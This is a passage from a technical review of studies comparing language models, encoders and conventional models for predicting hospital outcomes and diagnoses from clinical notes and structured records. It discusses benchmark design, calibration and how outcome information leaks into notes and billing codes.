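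Other corrections use error rates from the checked sample and assume that errors are rare. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (2024) uses a measured false-positive rate to adjust estimates. The theory in *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (2026) requires false positives and false negatives to be about as small as the sampling error. In the worked example, false flags affect 9% of patients and sampling error is around 3%, so it is doubtful that the theory applies.

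Without a checked sample, researchers have to make assumptions about errors instead of measuring them. *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data*, a study of diabetes in young adults, assumed that patients with sufficiently complete records had the correct diabetes status. The study acknowledges that this may have selected sicker people.

A corrected coefficient also should not be used in a model that still receives uncorrected flags. The corrected risk of 30% applies to a patient who has actually stopped the drug, while a patient flagged by the original extractor still has a risk of 20%. The correction becomes useful for prediction when the extractor changes. If a hand check of the new extractor gives a PPV of 0.91, the hospital can combine it with the true risks of 30% and 10% to calculate that a flagged patient now has a risk of 28%, without waiting to see which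 patients return.

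## Prediction tests on past patient records

Researchers test clinical prediction by giving a model part of the record of each patient whose outcome is already known, then comparing its estimates with what happened. Most of these studies compare a language model given only instructions with a model trained on thousands of patients. Their results conflict. On data from the same Boston hospital, language models reading clinical text ranked patients almost perfectly in one study and no better than chance in another.

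### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against gradient-boosted trees

Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, compared two OpenAI models with gradient-boosted trees on structured data only. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the models predicted whether an inpatient would go home within 24 hours. In MIMIC-IV, they predicted whether an emergency patient would move to intensive care within 24 hours, based on age, race, means of arrival, vital signs at triage and counts of earlier stays. For each task, the team gave the GPT models 1,500 patients and asked for a prediction and the likelihood that it was correct.

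| Model | Discharge, AUROC | Discharge, Brier score | Intensive care, AUROC | Intensive care, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4 with five similar patients as examples | 0.638 | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |

The trees ranked patients far better, and their calibration curve lay almost exactly on the diagonal. GPT-4's probabilities for discharge had a Brier score no better than that of giving every patient a 50% risk, which is always 0.25. GPT-3.5's low score of 0.060 for intensive care is misleading because a model that gives everyone a risk of zero also has a low Brier score when the event is rare. That model's score equals the share of patients who have the event.

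The discharge task favored the tree models. Most of its inputs came from audit logs, which record how staff use the chart, and the team had chosen the 15 log features that mattered most to a tree model. A language model's general training is unlikely to cover how chart activity at Vanderbilt relates to discharge. The team also entered −1 for missing numbers, which tree models can learn to treat as missing but a language model may treat as a real measurement. However, GPT-4 reached only 0.602 on the intensive care task, even though that task used ordinary clinical facts.

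GPT-4 treated demographic groups more evenly than the tree-based models did. This is only weak evidence in its favor, because a model that barely distinguishes between patients will also barely distinguish between groups. Brown and colleagues make a similar point.

*ClinicalBench* (2024), an earlier benchmark with its own set of language models, reached a similar result. It also found that further training helped language models on some tasks but not on readmission. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Brown and colleagues noted that it outperformed GPT-3.5 in most of their experiments. Their result is good evidence about those two models but provides little evidence about the models of 2026.

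### ClinicRealm on clinical notes

*ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on both clinical notes and tabular records. It included 15 generative language models, 5 smaller text encoders and 11 models for structured data. An encoder turns text into numbers that a classifier can use, but does not write text. The strongest encoder was GatorTron, which has 345 million parameters and had already been trained on clinical notes, including notes from MIMIC-III. Zhu and colleagues trained it further on patients with known outcomes, while the largest generative models received only a prompt.

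The most realistic task was to predict death in hospital from notes that doctors and nurses wrote in the first 24 hours of a MIMIC-III admission. DeepSeek-R1, an open model, reached an AUROC of 0.908, followed by GPT-5 at 0.898 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Think at 0.884. GatorTron, the trained model, reached 0.880, and Zhu and colleagues call the improvement over it significant.

The test set had 200 patients, of whom 20 died, so each death contributes at most 0.05 to the AUROC. Moving just one of these 20 patients from the bottom of the ranking to just above the middle could produce the whole difference of 0.028 between the models. A standard formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.82 to 0.99 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.78 to 0.98 for GatorTron. Because both models ranked the same patients, testing the difference directly would be somewhat more precise than comparing these intervals, but 20 deaths are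 too few to establish which model is better.

The models also read different amounts of text. Zhu and colleagues gave the prompted models up to 8,192 tokens but limited every model they trained to 512, even Clinical-Longformer, an encoder built to read 4,096. A day of intensive care notes can easily exceed 512 tokens, so GatorTron probably missed much of what DeepSeek-R1 received. The comparison cannot separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more text.

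The model ranked these patients with an AUROC near 0.9 from the first day's notes, even though it had no training on them. This result would be useful if a larger test confirmed it.

### Discharge summaries and the outcome they describe

Scores were higher with the discharge summary as input. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.979 and GPT-5 scored 0.976 for predicting death in hospital. In an earlier version of *ClinicRealm*, Zhu and colleagues reported 0.915 for GatorTron on the same task.

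The person who writes a discharge summary describes the whole stay and knows whether the patient survived, so Zhu and colleagues call predicting death from these summaries document classification. They removed words such as "expired" and "deceased", but a summary can reveal a death in many other ways, and this leakage needs its own tests. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, scored 0.966 on the summaries in the earlier version, but no more than 0.635 when it predicted death from the structured data in MIMIC-IV. This gap suggests that a model can recognize a death in a summary with little skill at estimating risk.

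Predicting readmission from a discharge summary is closer to a real forecast, because the readmission happens after the summary is written. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 0.876 and GPT-5 scored 0.863, compared with 0.778 for HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, the best trained text model in the earlier version. The test set contained 53 readmissions, so this difference is better supported than the one for first-day notes, although the same limits on input length apply.

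The definition of readmission may have inflated the result. All 200 test patients were labelled, 53 as readmitted and 147 as not readmitted, so the 17 who died in hospital must be among them. The study counts a death within 30 days of discharge as a readmission. If it labelled the deaths in hospital the same way, about a third of the patients labelled as readmitted had died in hospital, and their summaries described the deaths. If o3-mini-high also ranked all 17 at the top, its AUROC for the other 36 would be about 0.82.

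This labelling could also explain a strange result in the earlier version. DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.976 for death but only 0.582 for readmission, from the same summaries. If the model gave patients who died no chance of readmission, those 17 "readmissions" would rank at the bottom, and an AUROC of 0.86 for the remaining patients would fall to 0.58 overall. The published counts are not enough to tell whether this happened.

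### ClinicRealm on tables

For structured data, Zhu and colleagues used 17 physiological variables from MIMIC-IV, keeping the last value of each day for up to seven days and combining earlier values into one time step. AdaCare, a neural network designed for series of clinical measurements, had the highest AUROC for predicting death, at 0.943. It was trained on about 8,750 patients, and every prompted model scored lower.

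| Model and input | Death | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| AdaCare, fully trained | 0.943 | 0.823 |
| LSTM (a general network for sequences), fully trained | 0.931 | 0.825 |
| Best model trained on 10 patients | 0.800 | 0.703 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.860 | 0.627 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 0.840 | 0.739 |

The death results are not forecasts either, because they use measurements taken up to the end of the stay. A dying patient's last blood pressure and oxygen readings are often very abnormal, so 0.943 is a poor guide to how well AdaCare would predict death on the day of admission.

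Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4o's score of 0.860 as zero-shot, but the prompt included example cases. With the improved prompt and no examples, GPT-4o scored 0.762. Even so, a hospital with records of only ten patients, five of whom died, would have done better with a prompted language model than with any conventional model in the benchmark.

The tree models in the earlier version performed surprisingly badly. After training on all the available patients, CatBoost scored 0.712 for predicting death and XGBoost 0.646, while even a simple recurrent network scored 0.918. Trees predict hospital deaths much better elsewhere, so these probably received the repeated measurements in an unsuitable form. GPT-4o's lead over them is therefore weak evidence that language models can replace trees on tabular data.

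The best models could not be told apart on a second structured dataset, from 485 COVID-19 patients at Tongji Hospital in China. The task was so easy that CatBoost scored 0.994 for predicting death after training on ten patients and 0.992 after training on the full training set, which left almost no room for improvement.

### One prompt with both inputs

Zhu and colleagues also put the measurements and the discharge summary into one prompt. GPT-5 did better with both than with the measurements alone, but worse than with the summary alone.

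| GPT-5's input | Death | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 0.813 | 0.657 |
| Measurements and discharge summary | 0.920 | 0.738 |
| Discharge summary | 0.976 | 0.863 |

With 17 deaths, one patient accounts for 0.059 of the AUROC, so the drop from 0.976 to 0.920 could come from very few people. The larger drop for readmission, which had 53 positive cases, makes a real effect more likely. Measurements in list form worked best before the summary, but those written as sentences worked better after it.

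Zhu and colleagues conclude that extra data can dilute the strongest signal. That may be true of GPT-5 with this prompt, but a summary written after the stay already covers its main events and often reveals the outcome, so vital signs can add little to it. The result does not show that measurements would distract the model when a prediction is actually needed, while the notes describe an illness that is still developing. Trained fusion, which learns how much weight to give each input, did not show the same drop in performance.

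The table also doesn't show how notes and structured records compare in general, because seventeen physiological variables are a small part of a structured record. They exclude prescriptions, diagnosis codes and the number of previous admissions, all of which could help predict whether a patient like Mrs. Marsh will return. Her discharge summary would probably mention most of them.

### Diagnoses from admission notes

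Trained encoders did much better in a study of discharge diagnoses. In *CliniBench*, Grundmann, Frick and colleagues (2025) gave models the admission information from MIMIC-IV patients and asked them to predict the diagnoses billed at discharge. The team used only the first three characters of each diagnosis code, which still left more than 1,000 possible answers. Each model had to name 20 diagnoses per patient. The hospital-wide test sets contained about 56,000 notes, so sampling error is a minor concern.

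GatorTronS, a relative of GatorTron, included the patient's main diagnosis among its 20 predicted diagnoses in 81% of cases. Mistral-7B-Instruct had the best zero-shot result of 12 generative models, at 54%. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, with ten times as many parameters, reached 52%. Instructing the models to reason step by step did not reliably improve their results.

Grundmann and colleagues then added examples of past patients to the prompt. With five similar patients, chosen by word overlap between notes, Qwen2-72B-Instruct reached 53%. Selecting examples by their correct diagnoses, which no hospital could do for a new patient, raised the score to 63%, still well below the encoder's.

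The gap was smaller on other measures. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all diagnoses, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. GatorTronS scored 18.5%, and Qwen2-72B-Instruct with five similar patients scored 17.6%. The generative models found a larger share of the rare diagnoses. Adjusting GatorTronS's cut-offs raised its macro F1 to 26.0% but reduced the share of main diagnoses it found to 65%.

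Several parts of the design put the generative models at a disadvantage. The models wrote diagnoses in words, which other software matched to codes, so some correct answers may have received the wrong code. They also produced near-duplicates, such as "lung cancer" and "lung carcinoma", which left them with fewer than 20 distinct codes. The data license barred the team from sending notes to commercial services, so it used Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2, which were all old by 2026.

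In November 2026, members of the same group tested newer open models on 10,400 MIMIC-IV admissions for seven common complaints (Frick, Fast and colleagues, 2026, *MERLIN-DDx*). They again asked the models for the discharge codes.

| Model | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 5.0% |
| MedGemma-27B, prompted | 7.6% |
| Best encoder (150 million parameters), trained | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 11.2% |
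| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on correct codes | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on codes and reasoning | 18.2% |

Some prompted models now beat the encoder, partly because the models are newer and partly because the encoder had much less training data. It was trained on 7,299 admissions, while the two hospital-wide training sets in *CliniBench* contained more than 185,000 notes in total. A shortage of examples affects an encoder more than a prompted model because the encoder has to learn each diagnosis from them.

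Training a generative model worked better than prompting it or training the encoder. For the reasoning examples, other language models wrote an explanation for each case, and software kept those whose answers agreed sufficiently with a medical reference work or the patient's recorded diagnoses. Adding these examples raised Qwen3-14B's score by 3.7 percentage points over training on the codes alone. Frick and colleagues found no sign that this check improved the quality of the explanations, so the higher scores do not show that the model reasons more like a doctor.

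All the scores are low in absolute terms. A model with a macro F1 of 18.2% misses or wrongly predicts most rare diagnoses, partly because some of them arise during the stay and can't be known at admission.

### KAMELEON and near-chance results from text

*Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Model for Multimodal Electronic Health Record–Based Risk Prediction* (Datta, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes KAMELEON, a system built from two models. A language model with 8 billion parameters generates a prediction and an explanation from physicians' notes, summaries of medical literature and descriptions of similar patients. A conventional model then combines that output with the structured record. The researchers excluded discharge summaries and any notes written after the outcome.

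In *Improving Hospital Risk Prediction with Knowledge-Augmented Multimodal EHR Modeling*, a preprint by Datta, Cui and colleagues (2025), the language model alone did little better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5), even after training on patients with known outcomes. It scored 0.527 for death in hospital and 0.506 for readmission. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given only instructions, scored 0.510 and 0.498. Gradient-boosted trees using the structured record reached 0.866 for death.

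The way the models answered probably explains part of this gap. If a model answers only "yes" or "no", most pairs of patients are tied, and the AUROC reduces to

AUROC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2.

The trained language model had a sensitivity of 0.413 and a specificity of 0.641 for death, which average 0.527, exactly its AUROC. The other text-only models' AUROCs are also close to the average of their sensitivity and specificity, but those of the gradient-boosted trees are not. The study therefore seems to have scored the language models on yes-or-no answers and the trees on probabilities. A yes-or-no answer gives a patient with a 51% risk the same score as one with a 99% risk, which discards much of the ranking.

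Some models gave nearly every patient the same answer, so their AUROC was almost bound to be close to 0.5. MedGemma predicted death for 99% of the patients who died and 98% of those who survived. Asking it for probabilities might have revealed some ability to rank patients. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers for death were less extreme but provided almost no information about who would die, since it predicted death for 13% of the patients who died and 12% of those who survived.

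Another flaw in the readmission comparison is that the models seem to have been tested on different groups of patients, so their scores are not comparable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged about 93% of patients for readmission and had a PPV of 20%. When a model flags nearly everyone, its PPV is close to the share of patients who have the event, so about 20% of these patients must have been readmitted. In the study's test set, 3.8% were, which matches the rate of about 4% implied by the figures for KAMELEON's best readmission model. The figures for death are consistent with a single test set.

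The structured model may also have had an unfair advantage because its inputs included diagnosis codes. Hospitals often assign these after discharge, as with Mrs. Marsh's billing code of 11 March, and the codes can reflect complications that preceded a death.

The language model's output raised KAMELEON's AUROC for readmission from 0.691 to 0.844, even though the language model's own predictions were weak. The conventional model received an embedding of the written explanation as well as the prediction, and the explanation may preserve facts from the notes that a "yes" or "no" leaves out. The near-chance scores of these models' answers are therefore not evidence that the notes lack value.

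### Why the studies disagree

The main results look contradictory side by side.

| Study and task | Text | Prompted language model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ClinicRealm*, death (AUROC) | First 24 hours of notes | 0.908 | 0.880, same notes |
| *ClinicRealm*, death (AUROC) | Discharge summary | 0.979 | 0.915, same summaries |
| *CliniBench*, main diagnosis (share found) | Admission information | 54% | 81%, same text |
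| KAMELEON, death (AUROC) | Physicians' notes | 0.510 | 0.866, structured record |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Language models have learned from many medical textbooks and articles that describe the signs that a patient may die. A Boston hospital's choice among 1,000 billing codes, however, depends partly on the habits of its doctors and coders. An encoder can learn those habits from 100,000 local notes, but a prompted model has no way to learn them.

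Input length may also help explain why encoders did well in *CliniBench* but poorly in *ClinicRealm*. The main encoders in *CliniBench* read only 512 tokens, but the average admission text had fewer than 700, so they received most of it. In *ClinicRealm*, the same limit may have removed most of a long discharge summary, including the final sections on the patient's condition at discharge.

In KAMELEON, unlike in *ClinicRealm*, Datta and colleagues had a language model shorten the notes before prediction, which can remove details that indicate risk, and apparently scored yes-or-no answers. Their models were also smaller or older than the best ones in *ClinicRealm*.

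Training on local outcomes generally helps all types of model. Gupta and colleagues showed this for structured records written as text by comparing prompted and trained models, and the *MERLIN-DDx* results show it for notes. A hospital with thousands of suitable records should therefore test a trained language model as well as a prompted one and a conventional model.

### Tables rewritten as text and embedded

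Language models can contribute to tabular prediction by producing embeddings for a separate classifier. A hospital can rewrite each patient's structured record as text, embed the text with a language model, and train only a simple classifier on the embeddings.

*LLM Embeddings Match EHR Foundation Models*, a trade news report, describes a test of this method with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general model. The test mainly compared it with CLMBR-T-Base, which learned directly from sequences of medical codes in Stanford patients' records. The tasks came from EHRSHOT, a benchmark that also uses Stanford records, and included operational outcomes, laboratory results, new diagnoses and chest X-ray findings. The two models predicted about equally well, which is a good result for Qwen3-Embedding-8B because CLMBR-T-Base had the advantage of being trained on records from the test patients' hospital.

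When a hospital uses unfamiliar codes, an embedding model can still read their descriptions, while a model trained on a fixed list of codes cannot use any code outside that list. The researchers also tested the embedding method on data from UK Biobank, a large British health study whose records differ from Stanford's. The method's main weakness is probably exact numbers, since a text embedding may place a potassium of 5.3 very close to one of 6.3, even though the difference can be urgent.

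The choice of embedding model strongly affects prediction performance. In the earlier version of *ClinicRealm*, Zhu and colleagues trained a classifier on embeddings of discharge summaries from ordinary generative models. With Qwen2.5-7B's embeddings, the classifier predicted death with an AUROC of 0.645, compared with 0.884 when they asked the model directly. GatorTron's embeddings reached 0.895. Generative models learn to predict the next word, and the numbers they produce at the end of a text need not summarize all of it. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, by contrast, is built to produce embeddings and can take an instruction describing the prediction task.

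### Tabular foundation models and small datasets

Developers pretrain a tabular foundation model on a very large number of tables, many of them artificial. A hospital then gives the model a table of past patients with known outcomes and a row for the new patient, and it returns a probability without further training. TabPFN is the best-known example. Like a prompted language model, it learns from examples in its input, but it processes numbers directly instead of as text.

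These models are most relevant to the claim that language models do best when data are scarce. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* (Bigan and Dufour, 2026) describes situations where a prediction model would have to learn from a few tens of patients, such as rare diseases or a mid-stage drug trial whose results could help plan a larger one. Bigan and Dufour work for TinyPred, a company with an evident interest in small datasets, but the need they describe is real.

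The baselines in *ClinicRealm*'s small-data test were tree-based models and neural networks trained on ten patients. These methods normally need hundreds or thousands of patients, so they were weak baselines. *ClinicRealm* did not include a tabular foundation model or a simple clinical score that doctors already use, which needs no local training data. Either would have been a stronger baseline.

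Unlike a table-based model, a language model can use the names of fields. It has learned from medical texts that high creatinine suggests kidney trouble, while TabPFN has to infer the importance of a "creatinine" column from the patients in the table. This background knowledge could be decisive with ten patients, but with several thousand, the data will usually provide the same information more precisely.

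### Whether a stated probability can serve as a risk

A good ranking of patients by risk is enough to decide whom a nurse should call first, but a rule such as "arrange a home visit for anyone with a risk above 20%" requires calibrated probabilities. In zero-shot use, a language model writes the risk as a number in its answer, and that number has not been adjusted to match how often the event occurs at a particular hospital.

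Zhu and colleagues evaluated their death and readmission predictions with AUROC and a related measure. Neither depends on calibration, but their clinician review gives some indication of it. Five clinicians assessed 100 predictions from the best language model in each of four settings, which involved predicting death or readmission from either measurements or discharge summaries.

| | Event occurred | Event did not occur |
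|---|---|---|
| Model predicted the event | 15 | 60 |
| Model did not predict the event | 1 | 24 |

The models found 15 of the 16 events, but only 20% of their positive predictions were right, because they also flagged 60 of the 84 patients who did not have the event. Some of these models had AUROCs above 0.85, so the problem must lie largely in the cut-off or in probabilities that were too high. A better cut-off would have produced far fewer false alarms from the same rankings.

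In 28% of the 60 false alarms, at least one clinician found that the model's explanation contained an invented or incorrect fact. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that missed cases result from flawed reasoning about risk factors the model had identified correctly, but they base this on the only missed case in the sample.

Length of stay is a more direct example of badly scaled estimates. In the earlier version, GPT-4o's estimates of how long the Tongji COVID-19 patients would remain in hospital were off by an average of 14.6 days, although the average stay was only about 7 days. An underestimate cannot be off by more than the length of the stay, so GPT-4o must have overestimated many stays by a wide margin. A small recurrent network trained on local patients was off by an average of 2.1 days. Doctors at the hospital would have known roughly how long patients stayed, and including that figure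 in the prompt might have helped.

A hospital can correct stated probabilities if it has outcomes for enough past patients. A common method fits two numbers, a and b, in

logit(q) = a + b × logit(p),

where p is the stated probability, q is the corrected one, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose that 20% of patients with a stated risk of 50% actually die, and that b is 1. Then a is −1.39, and the correction turns a stated 50% into 20% and a stated 80% into 50%. As long as b is positive, the order of patients stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

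Fitting the correction's two numbers takes far fewer patients than training a complete model, but it cannot fix a poor ranking of patients by risk. In Brown and colleagues' study, corrected probabilities from GPT-3.5 would all lie close to the average risk, because the model could barely distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones. The correction also applies only to the model and prompt that produced the original probabilities. After an update to either, the hospital would have to check the correction again, just as it would after replacing an extractor.

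Turtel and colleagues train the language model itself on known outcomes, which can improve both ranking and calibration. This requires access to the model and more data than the two-number correction, which works with any commercial service that returns a probability.

### What stored records cannot test

All the notes in *ClinicRealm*, both diagnosis benchmarks, KAMELEON's data and half of Brown and colleagues' results came from the MIMIC family of datasets. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between studies from different hospitals. Doctors elsewhere use other abbreviations, record different details and treat other populations, and the experiment with Pakistani notes showed how much such differences can matter for extraction. A model could also have been trained on parts of a public dataset.

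Stored records also contain the effects of past treatment. If doctors recognized a patient's danger and saved her, her record shows that she survived. A test against that record counts a high predicted risk as an error, even though the warning would have been correct at the time. A model trained on such records learns the risk that remains after usual care. A hospital may want that estimate for planning beds, but it is a poor guide to who would benefit from treatment.

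A note can contain the doctor's own forecast. When a doctor writes that a patient is deteriorating and asks to meet the family, a language model can convert those words into a high probability of death. Such predictions can produce an excellent AUROC without telling the doctor anything new. To measure what a model adds, researchers would have to record clinicians' own estimates at the prediction time and compare them with the model's. None of the comparisons described here did that.

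A benchmark built from stored records can also collect every note dated within the first 24 hours, but a doctor may finish a note hours after seeing the patient, so a live system running at hour 24 might not have all of them. The admission texts in *CliniBench* and *MERLIN-DDx* differ even more from live notes, because the researchers made them by removing later sections from discharge summaries. The remaining sentences describe the patient's arrival, but their writer already knew how the stay had ended.

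Predicting rare events also produces many false alarms. *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* examines unplanned admissions soon after patients leave an emergency department, which follow 1% to 2% of discharges. If 1.5% of patients are admitted, a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% has a PPV of about 6%, so staff would follow up roughly 17 patients for each one who needed it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the follow-up costs and what it can prevent. The same paper notes that most evaluations measure only one aspect of a model, usually how well it ranks patients, while hospitals must also consider cost, safety and the data they have.

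A correct forecast helps a patient only if somebody can act on it. A model might have given Mrs. Marsh a high risk of readmission on 9 March because she had stopped collecting her tablets. Researchers can check from her stored record whether she was readmitted, but not whether a pharmacist's visit would have kept her at home.

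## Audits and stress tests of predictions made from notes

A model can achieve a high AUROC on past patients by relying on words that a live system would receive too late, or on words that repeat a decision somebody has already made. To find out what a prediction depends on, researchers audit the model by tracing its output back to parts of the record, or stress-test it by altering the record in a controlled way and measuring how much the prediction changes.

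### How leakage gets into a note

Clinicians may write a note hours after the event it describes and file it hours after that. George Hale, an invented 80-year-old patient, is in intensive care with septic shock, meaning that an infection has made his blood pressure dangerously low.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 May, 08:30 | Doctors and family agree to stop life support that afternoon |
| 2 May, 09:15 | A doctor opens a progress note, and the system dates it 09:15 |
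| 2 May, 14:50 | The doctor finishes the note and files it |
| 2 May, 15:00 | Nurses stop the drugs that support his blood pressure |
| 2 May, 16:20 | Mr. Hale dies |
| 3 May | A doctor writes the discharge summary |
| 10 May | Coders assign the billing codes |

Suppose a model must estimate at noon on 2 May whether Mr. Hale will die in hospital. A researcher who selects every note dated before noon will include the progress note, but a live system could not have read it until 14:50, and the doctor may have written half of it after noon. The test therefore gives the model information from the future, even though every timestamp looks correct.

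Even if the doctor had filed the note at 09:30, so that a live system could have read it at noon, it would still leak the outcome. The note records a decision that the nurses carry out at 15:00, so a model that predicts death from it relies on a plan already made. In *From Sentiment to Signal*, a perspective article on intensive care, Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026) consider such language the main way leakage enters studies of the tone of notes. Their examples include family meetings, limits on treatment and the move to comfort care.

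Researchers often try to remove leakage by deleting telltale words. Mr. Hale's discharge summary shows why that is not enough:

> Septic shock, no improvement on maximal support. Family meeting a.m. Pressors off 15:00, morphine infusion started. Chaplain attended. Expired 16:20. Belongings and bereavement leaflet given to daughter.

("Pressors" are drugs that raise blood pressure.)

If the word "expired" is removed from a discharge summary, the mentions of morphine, the chaplain and the leaflet still make the death obvious. If those sentences are removed too, a model can learn from the absence of the take-home drug list and follow-up appointment that a survivor's summary normally includes. Banning more words also starts to remove useful facts, since many patients who survive receive morphine too. These remaining clues may explain why models in *ClinicRealm* scored higher on discharge summaries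 than on first-day notes.

### Two audits of discharge prediction

Cho, Sutari and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine audited a model that predicts whether patients will go home the day after planned spine surgery. They combined notes with structured data in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) and concentrated on the notes in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026). Both papers report the same main results, so they amount to one experiment.

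1. The team trained BioClinicalBERT, a small encoder for clinical text, on notes from a group of 1,956 operations, 438 of which led to discharge the next day.
2. It calculated SHAP values for the training notes. A SHAP value estimates how much one token raises or lowers the predicted probability, averaged over many combinations of the other tokens.
3. It flagged tokens that were in the top 1% by SHAP value and also on a list of discharge-related words.
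4. It replaced the flagged tokens with a mask symbol and trained an identical model on the altered notes.

The most influential tokens included "discharge", its abbreviation "dc" and expressions of time such as "tomorrow". These cues remained even though the team had already filtered the notes by date.

| Input | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, before masking | 0.88 | 68% | 61% | 0.093 |
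| Notes, after masking | 0.85 | 57% | 66% | 0.071 |
| Structured record, gradient-boosted trees | 0.95 | 62% | 69% | 0.042 |

After masking, the model missed more discharges but gave fewer false alarms, and its probabilities were more accurate. The fall in AUROC is too small to interpret because, with 88 next-day discharges in the test set, the 95% interval around the original 0.88 is roughly 0.83 to 0.93.

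A small fall could mean that the model depended little on the masked words, or that it found the same information elsewhere. Cho and colleagues give an example that supports the second explanation, in which masking removes "tomorrow" from "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" but leaves "Likely home". They acknowledge that a model may infer a masked word from its surroundings. They did not mask random words for comparison, so some of the change may come from training on damaged text.

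The rule for selecting notes may have leaked the outcome. For patients who went home the day after surgery, the team kept only notes from the day of surgery. For the others, it excluded notes from the day before discharge onwards, so a patient who left on the fifth day after surgery could contribute notes from the second and third days. Any such note would identify the patient as someone who had stayed past the first day. Another passage in one of the papers describes the input as notes from the day of surgery only, which would avoid the problem.

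Masking seemed to have a much larger effect on models that combined notes with structured data. Three of the four stopped predicting discharge for anybody. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the masking, but their figures suggest the cause was a drop in the share of patients who went home. Before masking, 70 of the 313 patients used for checking (22%) went home the next day. After masking, a model that predicted no discharges was right 96% of the time, so only about 4% of the patients it was scored on went home. When an event is that rare, models seldom give anyone a probability above 50%. The Brier score also falls automatically when an event becomes this rare, so the improvement from 0.09 to 0.02 is not evidence of better calibration.

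The audit therefore shows which words the model used, but not how much of its accuracy depended on them. It also doesn't show that using them was wrong. A surgeon who writes "likely home tomorrow" on the day of the operation is giving an informed opinion, which is useful to a hospital planning its beds.

### When a note contains the clinician's own forecast

A progress note may include a forecast such as "I am worried she will not get through the weekend". The forecast can be wrong, so it does not reveal the outcome as a decision to stop treatment would, and a live system can properly use it. But a model may then reach a high AUROC by repeating what the team already believes.

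Clinicians can predict patient outcomes fairly well. Martin-Loeches and Cai cite a study of 303 intensive care patients in which physicians predicted death within six months with an AUROC of 0.76, or 0.90 when they felt confident. On ordinary wards, nurses' worry alone predicted deterioration with an AUROC of 0.81. Adding signs of worry to a score based on vital signs raised its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91.

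The general tone of the notes is much less informative. Among 27,477 patients in MIMIC-III, adding the average tone of the nursing notes to a severity score raised the AUROC for death within 30 days only from 0.809 to 0.819. A single number for tone loses most of what a nurse has written, so the notes may still contain useful judgements.

Whether a prediction that repeats the team's belief is useful depends on who receives it. A bed manager cannot read the notes of 400 patients, and a doctor covering several wards at night may not know that a nurse was worried at 17:00. Both can benefit from a model that passes the concern on. But a doctor who writes that she is worried and then sees the model return a high risk may mistake the output for an independent second opinion when it repeats her own.

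The problem is worse when the outcome is a treatment. A worried doctor is more likely to put a patient on a ventilator, so a model that predicts ventilation from the doctor's worry is partly predicting the doctor's next decision. Martin-Loeches and Cai recommend outcomes that a note cannot cause, such as a sustained fall in blood pressure.

They also propose using the clinician's forecast as something to compare with the measurements. One model would estimate the risk of deterioration from structured data and another from notes, and the difference between them would be

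D = logit(risk from structured data) − logit(risk from notes).

If the measurements imply a risk of 30% and the notes imply 10%, D is −0.85 − (−2.20) = 1.35. A positive value means the patient's measurements look worse than the written assessment. The team may have missed a deterioration, or noticed it but not yet recorded it. Old copied text, a faulty sensor or an error in either model could produce the same result, so the score can only prompt someone to look again. The proposal is untested and would require software to remove measurements from the notes, since otherwise both models would use the same blood pressure readings.

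### Codes and orders leak too

Structured data can leak labels just as badly. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted in-hospital death for MIMIC-IV patients using only the diagnosis codes from the same admission. Three ordinary models reached AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used laboratory values, vital signs and drugs.

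Coders finalize diagnosis codes after discharge, so the models were using information recorded after the fact. Codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the strongest predictors. One model also relied on a code for a superficial injury to the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable. If so, the code indicates how the stay went even though the injury itself is not dangerous.

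The team then reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies that used MIMIC data. Of the 92 that predicted an event during the same admission, 37 (40%) used that admission's diagnosis codes, although MIMIC's documentation warns against it. KAMELEON's structured model had the same weakness. When tables beat notes, leaked codes may therefore explain part of the difference. The strong structured result in the spine surgery audit also needs checking because procedure codes were among the main predictors, and final billing codes, unlike codes from the surgical schedule, are not available before the operation.

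Limiting a model to diagnosis codes that US hospitals flag as "present on admission" does not stop it from depending on information from after discharge, because coders add the flag after assigning the codes. Codes from earlier admissions are safer, provided nobody has since edited them in a payment dispute.

Orders, like clinicians' forecasts, can reveal what a doctor already suspects. The intravenous furosemide in Mrs. Marsh's table shows that a doctor suspected heart failure at 14:30, 40 minutes before the note that named it. A test order can reveal a suspicion even before there is a result. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a review, gives the example of sepsis labels that depend on when doctors order blood cultures or start antibiotics. A model that receives those orders may be detecting treatment for sepsis instead of predicting the disease. The review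 recommends repeating the analysis with a definition of sepsis that leaves out antibiotics.

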